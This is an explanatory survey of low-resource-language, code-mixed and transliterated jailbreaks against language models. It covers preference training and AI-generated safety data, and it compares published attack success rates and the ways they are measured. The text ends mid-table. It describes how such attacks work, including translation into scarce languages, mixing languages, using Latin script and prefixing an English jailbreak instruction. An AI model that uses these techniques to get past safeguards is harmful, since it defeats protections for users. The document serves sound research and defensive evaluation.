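# Low-Resource-Language and Mixed-Language Jailbreaks and What They Show About AI-Generated Safety Data

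## Safety training with AI feedback, and what a low-resource language is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A low-resource-language jailbreak makes the same harmful request in a language with little text available for training, such as Javanese or Swahili. A mixed-language jailbreak uses two or more languages in one prompt. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes deliberate attackers from people who ask in their own language and unintentionally get an answer that an English speaker would not have got. The paper measures both cases with MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English into nine languages.

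Developers increasingly use models to write, translate and rank the examples used to train other models to refuse harmful requests. This is most tempting in languages where human annotators are hard to find. Depending on the details of the training process, such data could fix the weaknesses that low-resource-language and mixed-language jailbreaks exploit, or pass them on to the next model.

### How a model learns to refuse

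In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns grammar, facts and whatever languages occur often enough, but not a sensible policy on what to answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the people who wrote the text had a wide variety of goals, not all of them worth imitating.

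The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a far smaller set of prompts with good responses. For safety, these include harmful requests followed by refusals. Good responses are laborious to write, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. So the developer samples two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l* (w and l for "winner" and "loser").

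The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a labeller preferring one response to another is σ(difference between their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 1.5 and 1.0 differ by 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that labellers will pick the higher-scored response 62% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the model gives a high probability to the choices labellers actually made.

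Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty, weighted by a number called β, for drifting from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there partly because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. By the same reasoning, a reward model trained only on English pairs may be inaccurate when it scores Bengali.

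Reward models are hard to train well, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a poor one can greatly affect the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate one. It rests on a piece of algebra. The penalised objective has an exact best solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the language model itself:

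$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is a normalising term that is expensive to estimate. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So Z cancels. What remains of each response's reward is β times a log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that response:

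$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss for one preference pair depends on the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

The subscript θ marks the model in training. Before the first update it is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, with β = 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about one-twentieth as probable. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is again about 0.62, the loss is −log(0.62), or about 0.47, and further training lowers it.

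If the labeller had marked the wrong response, the margin would flip to −0.5 and the loss would rise to about 0.97. DPO also weights each pair by how badly the current model orders it, and the weight here is 0.38 with the right label and 0.62 with the wrong one. A mislabelled pair therefore changes the model more than a correct one, at least until the model has learned the mistake.

The formula has no term for language. Training on an English pair makes an English refusal more likely after an English prompt. It affects the response to the same request in Bengali only because the two languages share parameters, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Most of the disagreement about multilingual jailbreaks is, directly or indirectly, about how much transfer occurs.

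### Feedback from a model instead of people

In AI feedback, a model does the labeller's job. The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant without any human labels of harm. People supplied a list of written principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples, and models did the rest of the work.

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The helpful model usually complied. The researchers then instructed the same model to criticise its response against one of 16 principles, for instance by identifying ways in which it was unethical or illegal, and to rewrite the response accordingly. They did this four times per prompt, drawing a principle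 at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten responses, along with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

The fine-tuned model then wrote one pair of responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better according to a given principle. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label, so a pair could be labelled 80/20 instead of having one response simply marked as better. Bai and colleagues mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and then used it for reinforcement learning.

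Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants rated this one less harmful than assistants trained on human labels of harm. Some of that difference may come from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion, as Bai and colleagues say. They also found that the written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the rewritten responses were generally less harmful anyway. The procedure can therefore work in English despite many flawed criticisms, but it isn't obvious that it would in a language the model writes badly.

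The approach spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers at Google extended AI feedback from harmlessness to helpfulness and summarisation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it a major trend, in part because ranking by a model costs much less than ranking by people. DPO can use the resulting pairs just as it uses human ones. The most important drawback here is that a model labels consistently, so if its principles are flawed, it instils the flaws consistently too, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. Mistakes by many human labellers are scattered and partly cancel out, but a single model that misreads a Bengali idiom is likely to misread it in every pair where the idiom occurs.

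### One English pair in a second language

The cheapest way to get safety data in another language is to translate existing English data. Deng and colleagues did this in 2023 with a procedure they named Self-Defence. A model expands a handful of English examples, some harmful and some ordinary, into a larger set, then translates that set into each target language. The developer fine-tunes the same model on all the data together. In their trial, Deng and colleagues turned 50 English examples into 500 across ten languages, with no human annotation beyond the initial seeds. Each of their examples was a prompt with a single response, but developers can produce preference pairs the same way.

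In one such pair, the prompt is [harmful request], the chosen response is a refusal with a reason, and the rejected response provides what was requested. A developer wants to train the model to behave the same way in Bengali.

Translation can change a prompt's meaning. If the harmful sense is lost, the chosen response refuses a harmless question, and the pair trains over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests. Even a faithful translation may not reflect what a Bengali speaker would type or the harms that matter locally. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) found that translated English benchmarks were a poor guide to culturally specific harms.

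The developer could skip translation and have a model write both responses directly in Bengali. But a refusal is short and formulaic, while a compliant answer is long and specific, so a model with weak Bengali may write a passable refusal and a garbled answer. From that pair, the model being trained could learn to prefer fluent text over broken text without learning much about harm.

Translating the responses avoids this but introduces other errors. In one project in the review, Paul and colleagues used a very large language model to translate preference data into Hindi, because standard machine translation corrupts code, formulas and web addresses. They then filtered the output for quality before fine-tuning and DPO. In another, Ge and colleagues designed a translation method specifically to preserve toxicity, since some ways of translating safety datasets lose the harmful intent, as Lemofouet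 and colleagues note. If the rejected response becomes milder in translation, the contrast that the pair was supposed to teach gets weaker.

The developer still has to rank the Bengali responses. One option is to copy the label from the English pair, which assumes that the better response in English is also better in Bengali. This is mostly safe when one response clearly refuses and the other clearly answers, but much less safe when both are refusals of different quality. The other option is to have an LLM judge (a language model that decides which response is better) rank the Bengali texts afresh. The ranking then depends on how well the judge reads Bengali, which is itself disputed. The DPO arithmetic above shows the effect of a wrong ranking.

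### Which languages count as low-resource

Most studies of multilingual jailbreaks sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the pretraining text for most large models. Deng and colleagues called a language high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource if it was between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it was under 0.1%. A language's share has little to do with how many people speak it. *The Obscure Limitation of Modular Multilingual Language Models* (2023) lists Bengali with 300 million speakers and 0.093% of Common Crawl, compared with 46.32% for English.

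The bottom tier covers a very wide range. Javanese, at 0.002% in the same list, has about one forty-sixth of Bengali's share, yet both are classed as "low-resource". *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) puts Yoruba at 0.0009% of a crawl from early 2025 and places it in a fourth tier, "extremely low-resource". A finding that holds for Bengali because a model has seen a moderate amount of it may not hold for Yoruba, which has roughly a hundredth of Bengali's share.

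Nor do researchers agree on where the lines go. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) states outright that no universal cutoff exists, and applies the 0.1% line to a different estimate of online content. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) the medium tier reaches down to 0.01%, which would take in Bengali. *MUG-Eval* (2025), a test of how well models generate text in 30 languages, borrows another classification altogether. The same four languages come out like this:

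| | Arabic | Hindi | Indonesian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | medium | medium | medium | low |
| *The Obscure Limitation of Modular Multilingual Language Models* | medium | low | medium | low |
| *MUG-Eval* | high | high | medium | medium |

Hindi appears in all three tiers. A language's tier can change even when the thresholds are fixed, because the web changes. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied the cutoffs of Deng and colleagues to a crawl from November 2024, and Bengali moved up to medium and Indonesian to high. Bengali was one of the three low-resource languages in MultiJail. Readers therefore can't compare averages for "low-resource languages" across studies without checking which languages each study includes.

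The share is also only a proxy for what a model was trained on, because developers add text of their own. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese company, was trained on a larger proportion of Chinese than Common Crawl contains. The measurement is coarse, too. According to Common Crawl's statistics page on Hugging Face, the figures come from an automatic detector that can identify 160 languages, and each web page counts only towards its primary language, so a page half in Hindi and half in English is counted as one or the other.

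Code-switching means using two or more languages within one utterance or prompt, as when someone begins a sentence in Hindi and finishes it in English. Lemofouet and colleagues stress that it is a normal way to communicate in many African settings, not a trick that attackers invented. Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for example, because their keyboard makes it easier. A model receives different tokens for transliterated Hindi than for the same words in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. A safety dataset in standard written Hindi may contain no code-switched or transliterated text.

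### Why refusals might not carry over

Most later explanations start from an idea that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities in areas where it was never taught to refuse. The model can follow a prompt from such an area, but the prompt is too unfamiliar to trigger a refusal. Wei and colleagues gave translation into another language as one example. They also warned that the mismatch may get worse in larger models if abilities keep spreading and developers do not extend safety training to match.

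Deng and colleagues read their own results in the same way: models acquire many languages in pretraining, while the safety training that follows is mostly in English. As a description this seems right. It says less about the cause than it appears to, because a refusal can fail to reach a language for several different reasons, and they call for different repairs. Lemofouet and colleagues blame uneven pretraining, a shortage of preference data in the languages themselves and poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety, all at once. The research since 2023 offers four explanations, the last of which disputes that there is still much of a gap to explain:

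- Safety examples are missing: the model understands the language well enough, but its safety training contained too few examples in it.
- The model knows the language too poorly for safety training in it to take hold, however many examples a developer adds.
- The model recognises internally that the request is harmful, but in that language the recognition does not lead to a refusal.
- The gap was a feature of earlier models, and in newer ones it has closed or even reversed.

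## What translated requests did to earlier models

In October 2023, three research groups independently published tests of whether chatbots that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in translation. Each group translated a set of harmful prompts, sent every version to a model, machine-translated the replies into English and had people or another model judge them. All three found more harmful answers outside English, but the rates they reported for low-resource languages range from 10% to 79%. Much of that spread comes from which languages they chose and how they counted.

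### GPT-4 in twelve languages

The 79% comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). They used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions in English, into twelve languages. The low-resource languages were Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, the mid-resource ones were Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew, and the high-resource ones were Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi. They grouped languages by how much raw and labelled text exists, while Deng and colleagues used share of Common Crawl. As a result, Bengali, Hindi and Arabic are each one tier higher here than in Deng and colleagues' grouping.

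The target was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Human annotators gave each reply one of three labels:

- *Bypass* meant that the reply stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one step towards it.
- *Reject* meant that GPT-4 refused, tried to dissuade the user, or claimed not to understand the language.
- *Unclear* covered everything else, such as nonsense, misreadings and descriptions with nothing to act on. In some of these replies GPT-4 took "script" to mean a stage play instead of a program.

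Only a bypass counted as a success. The first three columns of the table show averages across the languages in each group. The last column shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer in at least one of the group's four languages.

| | Bypass | Reject | Unclear | Bypass in any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 95.2% | 1.4% | 11.0% |
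| Middle | 8.3% | 88.7% | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 79.0% |

The 79% success rate is for an attacker who tries four low-resource languages in turn. Attacks using just one of these languages succeeded 35% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 53% by language. That average is still about ten times the rate for a single high-resource language, so the gap between low- and high-resource languages remains even when each language is counted separately.

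Yong and colleagues compared translation's 79% success rate with the 56% achieved by a popular English jailbreak prompt against the same model, and concluded that translation was as effective as the best known attacks or better. But the translation figure allowed four tries at each request, while the jailbreak figure allowed one. With one try each, the most successful language reached 53%, slightly below the jailbreak prompt. That is still a remarkable result for an attack that adds nothing to the original request.

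The study could not explain the failures. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages, and the researchers did not investigate whether the many unclear replies came from bad translations of the prompts or from GPT-4's weak command of the language.

### MultiJail

Deng and colleagues used human translators for MultiJail, which removes one of those doubts. Of its 315 prompts, 300 are opening messages from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful output, and 15 come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The nine languages are high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). A separate group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

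The researchers tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo) and the same version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues had used. GPT-4 also judged the replies. It labelled a reply unsafe if the reply contained harmful content or directly answered the harmful request, invalid if the reply was unnatural or irrelevant, and safe otherwise. In a pilot with 15 prompts in 30 languages, its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

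| Unsafe answers | ChatGPT, average per language | ChatGPT, any of three | GPT-4, average per language | GPT-4, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | | 0.95% | |
| High-resource | 4.34% | 10.79% | 3.60% | 5.71% |
| Medium-resource | 11.32% | 26.98% | 4.13% | 9.21% |
| Low-resource | 14.92% | 35.24% | 10.16% | 22.86% |

For both models, the average unsafe rate rises as language resources get scarcer, and the low-resource rate is about three times the high-resource one. But each tier has only three languages, so one language can change the average a lot. ChatGPT's low-resource average of 14.92% combines one language at 28% with two at 7.9% and 8.6%, and the highest rate in the high-resource tier was also 7.9%. Without the language at 28%, the low-resource average would fall below the medium one. GPT-4's results fit the pattern better, because all three low-resource languages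 had higher unsafe rates than any of the other six. The smallest gap was 20 unsafe answers to 16, out of 315 per language.

Clumsy translation does not seem to be why the prompts succeed. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

The rates above are for what Deng and colleagues call the unintentional scenario, in which the translated prompt is sent on its own. They conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident. This holds only for people who ask something harmful. Most of the prompts came from people who were trying to make a model misbehave, so 14.92% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary Swahili speaker gets an unsafe answer. But some ordinary users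 do ask dangerous questions without intending a jailbreak, and a missing refusal matters a great deal when a person in distress asks about self-harm.

In the intentional scenario, the researchers put a well-known English jailbreak instruction in front of each translated prompt, as an attacker might after searching the web. It was the same instruction that Yong and colleagues had used for comparison. Unsafe rates jumped, and the difference between tiers almost disappeared:

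| With the English jailbreak instruction | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| High-resource | 81.90% | 40.21% |
| Medium-resource | 81.48% | 37.14% |
| Low-resource | 79.37% | 44.76% |

Deng and colleagues suggest that the instruction dominates the model's decision, so the language of the request hardly matters. This is plausible for ChatGPT. The tiers had differed because ChatGPT refused less reliably in some languages than in others, and those differences shrink when an instruction defeats four-fifths of refusals in every tier. The explanation is less complete for GPT-4, which still gave safe answers more than half the time. Its rate of unsafe answers was about 12 percentage points higher in other languages than in English, but varied little with how low-resource the language was.

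In a further test, the researchers translated the jailbreak instruction as well, and ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instruction. If so, its poor command of those languages weakened the attack, even though it had refused less often in them when the request was sent alone.

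### XSafety

The third benchmark, XSafety, covers widely spoken languages instead of scarce ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, built it from 2,800 prompts on 14 safety issues. They took most of the prompts from an existing Chinese test and provided them in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, French, Hindi and Bengali. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the prompts and altered some that would not have been harmful in the culture concerned.

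ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and an average of 15.9% in the other languages. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the rates were 10.3% and 18.7%. Two open models, LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, also did worse outside English. The problem in 2023 extended to languages with plenty of text on the web, such as German, where ChatGPT's rate was 14.7%.

However, XSafety is a broader test than the other two. Its prompts include insults, biased remarks and questions that take common sense to recognise as dangerous, so an unsafe answer doesn't always mean the model failed to refuse a plainly harmful request.

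### What counts as a success

More attempts per prompt can by themselves more than double the measured rate of unsafe answers. ChatGPT's average rate across three low-resource languages was 14.92%, but it rose to 35.24% when Deng and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if it drew an unsafe answer in any of the three. If the failures in each language had been statistically independent, the combined rate would have been about 40%. The actual rate was a little lower because the same prompts drew unsafe answers in more than one language somewhat more often than chance would produce.

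Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general rule. If a prompt has probability *p* of succeeding on one try, and the tries are independent, its probability of succeeding at least once in *K* tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each try has a probability *p* = 0.01 of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Repeated tries can work without a clever attack. The researchers sent 160 unmodified prompts from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Per-language and any-language success rates should not be compared with each other, because the first is the right measure for a user who speaks that language and the second is for a persistent attacker with a translation tool.

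A reply that isn't a refusal may be harmful, but it may also be useless or unrelated to the request. If Yong and colleagues had counted every reply except a refusal as a success, their average success rate for a low-resource language would have risen from 35% to 79% (the match with their any-language figure is a coincidence). Most of the additional replies were gibberish, misunderstandings or vague descriptions.

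Irrelevant replies can also make a model look safe, so an unsafe rate alone can't distinguish a model that refuses from one that barely speaks the language. Deng and colleagues ran MultiJail on Vicuna, which had received no specific safety training, and its unsafe rate fell from 40% in high-resource languages to 29% in low-resource ones. But 62% of its low-resource replies were invalid. Among valid replies, the unsafe share rose from 44% to 75%. Llama 2's chat model had an unsafe rate of only 1.7% in low-resource languages, but a third of its replies were invalid.

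Even a relevant, compliant reply may be of little use to an attacker. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a published example from Yong and colleagues in one of the low-resource languages. GPT-4's reply began much as the original had, with an apparent willingness to help, but the rest was a list of generic steps with no usable detail. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues later called the attack "at best only partially successful" in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024).

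Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores the quality of the answer as well as the absence of a refusal:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies to a range of jailbreaks. A method that only searched for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT with a GPT-4o-mini judge was off by 0.01 on average.

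Yong and colleagues put nonsense and empty descriptions in a separate category, so Souly and colleagues are not quite fair to list their translation study among those that count any non-refusal as a success. Still, a reply needed only one relevant step to count, which is a low standard. One of the published successes explains that a VPN lets people get around state censorship, which is widely known. Yong and colleagues also noted that replies to the English jailbreak prompt were more detailed than replies to translated requests.

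The criticism therefore lowers the estimate of how much these attacks would have helped a competent criminal. It has much less effect on the finding that GPT-4 refused 95% of the time in high-resource languages but only 21% in low-resource ones, because those rates don't depend on the quality of the other replies. The refusal rates may also be more informative than reply quality for someone deciding which languages need more safety data.

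### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, found no consensus on how to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded, so identical percentages can describe different results. Both Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues report a 79% success rate against the same version of GPT-4. Yong and colleagues counted a request if it succeeded in any of four low-resource languages, with nothing added to it. Deng and colleagues counted a request if it succeeded in any of nine high- and low-resource languages, with a jailbreak instruction attached.

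The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the prompts. The same version of ChatGPT, answering in Chinese, gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of MultiJail prompts and 8.1% of XSafety prompts. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are essentially the same request, so a model that answers that request in some language will look worse than it would on a more varied set.

The choice of languages probably accounts for most of the difference between the two GPT-4 studies. Across the five languages that both tested (Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali), GPT-4's average rate of harmful answers was 6.1% in one study and 5.5% in the other, despite different prompts, translators and judges. The studies' low-resource tiers had no language in common, and the averages there were 35% and 10%.

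Judges make mistakes too, and not equally often in every language. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured rate, on average, as

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time in both English and Bengali, and that the judge catches 90% of them in either language. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless English replies but 8% of harmless Bengali ones, which have been through machine translation, the measured rates are 5.5% and 12.1%. The whole gap is then an error of measurement.

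Something similar happened on a smaller scale in XSafety, whose judge, ChatGPT, could answer only yes or no and so could not mark a reply as invalid. Wang and colleagues had people relabel a sample of ChatGPT's answers in eight of the ten languages, leaving out Arabic and Bengali. The judge was right 95% of the time in English and between 86% and 92% of the time in the others. It labeled 2.0% of the English answers unsafe and an average of 10.4% in the other languages, while the human labels put those rates at 2.3% and 8.5%. Using the human labels therefore narrowed the gap between English and the other languages by about a quarter.

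## Prompts that mix languages

All the prompts described so far were in a single language, but many people mix languages when they write. Bangla speakers online use Bengali script, Latin letters, and sentences containing English, Hindi or Urdu words, according to *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) calls code-switching the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging apps. Researchers often call it code-mixing when the switch comes within a sentence.

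A filter that rejected every mixed-language prompt would stop some attacks but also shut out a very large number of ordinary users. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) warns of a milder version of this mistake, in which efforts to remove toxic text also suppress legitimate dialect and speech about identity. Developers need models that can tell harmful mixed-language prompts from harmless ones, but evaluations have concentrated on the harmful ones.

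### Up to ten languages in one prompt

Much of the later work refers back to Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*. They took the 315 MultiJail prompts and had GPT-4o merge the ten language versions of each into one prompt, which contained about eight languages on average and was one-fifth English. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o then judged separately whether each reply contained unsafe content, whether it contained a refusal, and whether it was relevant to the request. Six of the models, averaged together, come out like this:

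| | English | One high-resource language | One medium-resource language | One low-resource language | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 14.2% | 17.0% | 21.6% | 26.0% | 30.4% |
| Contains a refusal | 97.5% | 89.3% | 81.6% | 61.7% | 54.2% |
| Relevant reply | 92.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 63.2% | 74.4% |

Mixing roughly doubles the attack success rate compared with English. The abstract claims a gain of 46.7%, which matches none of the six models, since the smallest relative increase among them is 91%. (One model's success rate on mixed prompts happens to be 46.7%, which may be where the number came from.)

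The English baseline looks too high, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the English prompts contained a refusal 98.8% of the time, but the judge, GPT-4o, found unsafe content in 15.4% of them. Nearly all of those "unsafe" replies must therefore have included a refusal. Deng and colleagues had found that an earlier version of the model gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the same English prompts. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled refusals as unsafe, the true gap between English and mixed prompts is wider than the one in the table.

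Mixed prompts succeeded only 4.4 percentage points more often than prompts in a single low-resource language, and the models also understood them better. The ratio of unsafe replies to relevant ones was about 41% in both cases. Much of the advantage of mixing may therefore come from the model understanding the request better rather than from weaker refusals.

Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception, producing unsafe content for only 3.2% of mixed prompts, compared with 6% to 13% of prompts in the three non-English languages tested on their own. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on the English originals, most of which came from Anthropic's own red-teaming data. That would explain Claude's 1.3% rate in English, but it's less clear why it would help more with mixed prompts than with straightforward translations.

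The researchers also varied the languages in the prompts. They generated 160,965 prompts from every combination of two, four, six, eight or ten languages and tested them on GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 model. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of languages rose. Because the researchers used every combination, the average resource level was the same at each number, so it can't explain that trend. With the number fixed at six, attacks also succeeded more often as the languages became lower-resource. Even two languages were more effective than one, which matters more for ordinary users than the ten-language result because hardly anyone writes in ten languages at once.

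When a model produced all the translations from the English prompt, average attack success fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, while the share of relevant replies rose from 74% to 85%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model chose formal, direct wording, whereas the human translators had used slang and jargon. A developer who generates mixed-language safety data automatically may therefore get prompts that are easier to refuse than the ones people write.

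### One other language, or another script

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, studied the more common case of one language mixed with English, testing three small open models in ten languages. On prompts about widely recognised harms, mixing raised the average attack success rate from 9% to 68% for Phi, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 18% to 72% for Mistral. On prompts about locally sensitive subjects, such as caste, success rates were already between 37% and 75% without mixing, and rose to between 69% and 85% with it.

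These increases are much larger than those Yoo and colleagues found, probably in part because the definition of harm was broader. GPT-4o, again the judge, checked for violations of cultural respect and neutrality as well as safety. The baseline was English, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using Hindi or Arabic at all.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) does separate them. It puts 385 AdvBench prompts into 18 languages in four resource tiers and compares plain translation with code-switching and transliteration. The code-switched prompts are mostly in English, with part in the other language. The paper tests three open models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse.

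Under plain translation, the attack success rate against Llama rose from about 8% in the highest tier to over 70% in the two lowest. In the lowest tier, it averaged nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. The success rate of code-switching varied much less by tier and was moderate to high in all of them. In three lowest-tier languages, code-switching succeeded 46% to 85% of the time against Llama and 42% to 62% against Aya, where it exceeded the tier's average for plain translation. Against Llama, it was less successful than translation in two of those languages, at 82% and 85% compared with 100% and 97%.

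Some of these rates are high because Ifebi and colleagues count a reply as a success unless their judge classifies it as a refusal. They first remove replies that are very short or in the wrong language, but vague or useless answers still count. The shallower slope for code-switching is more informative than the absolute numbers, but it isn't surprising. If most of the prompt is English, the model can follow it even if it knows little of the other language, and any effect of that language's scarcity on refusals comes from only part of the text.

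The wording of a translation mattered too. Prompts machine-translated several times succeeded more often than prompts translated once, and in two cases the success rate rose from about 15% to about 50%. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, so machine-translated safety data may not be interchangeable with the original.

Transliteration gave the most extreme results, which depended on the language's usual script. Putting the prompt into Latin letters led to success rates between 84% and 99% for several languages normally written in other scripts, including some with plenty of training text. For languages that already use Latin letters, the rate often fell close to zero. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more than resource level here.

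The high rates are plausible, but the low ones look suspect. In one language that already uses the Latin alphabet, Qwen's rate fell from 90% under plain translation to 0% under transliteration, even though converting the text to Latin letters should barely change it. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely than an improvement in safety. Qwen's results also differed from the pattern in one language with a non-Latin script, where transliterated prompts succeeded less often than the English baseline.

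Kabir and colleagues provide better evidence on transliteration, using a single language and larger, newer models. They wrote the same Bangla prompts in Bengali script, in Latin letters, and in a mixture with English, Hindi or Urdu. Then they measured how often six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, responded appropriately to 1,351 offensive or harmful prompts. The average was 78.3% in Bengali script, 77.0% for the mixture and 68.0% in Latin letters.

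Mixing languages therefore reduced these models' performance only a little, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did very slightly better on mixed prompts. Transliteration reduced performance more, though partly for reasons unrelated to harmful compliance. The appropriate response to merely offensive prompts was a useful answer, and two models gave one only 25% and 33% of the time when the prompts were in Latin letters. They also rarely complied with harmful requests in that form, probably because they couldn't read it. Kabir and colleagues also cite IndicJR, a study of Indian languages, which found that transliterated or mixed prompts succeeded less often when the model had to reply in a fixed format. The direction of the effect can evidently depend on the task as well as the script.

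### Guard models

Many developers place a guard model in front of the main one, so a mixed prompt may have to get past two systems. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, ran four guard models on MultiJail and on the mixed prompts of Yoo and colleagues. They report F1, a score that combines how many harmful prompts a guard catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The MultiJail prompts are all harmful, so no alarm can be false, and F1 reduces to

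$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

where *r* is the share of prompts caught. A score of 75.3 means that the guard caught about 60% of them.

| F1 | English | Other single languages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
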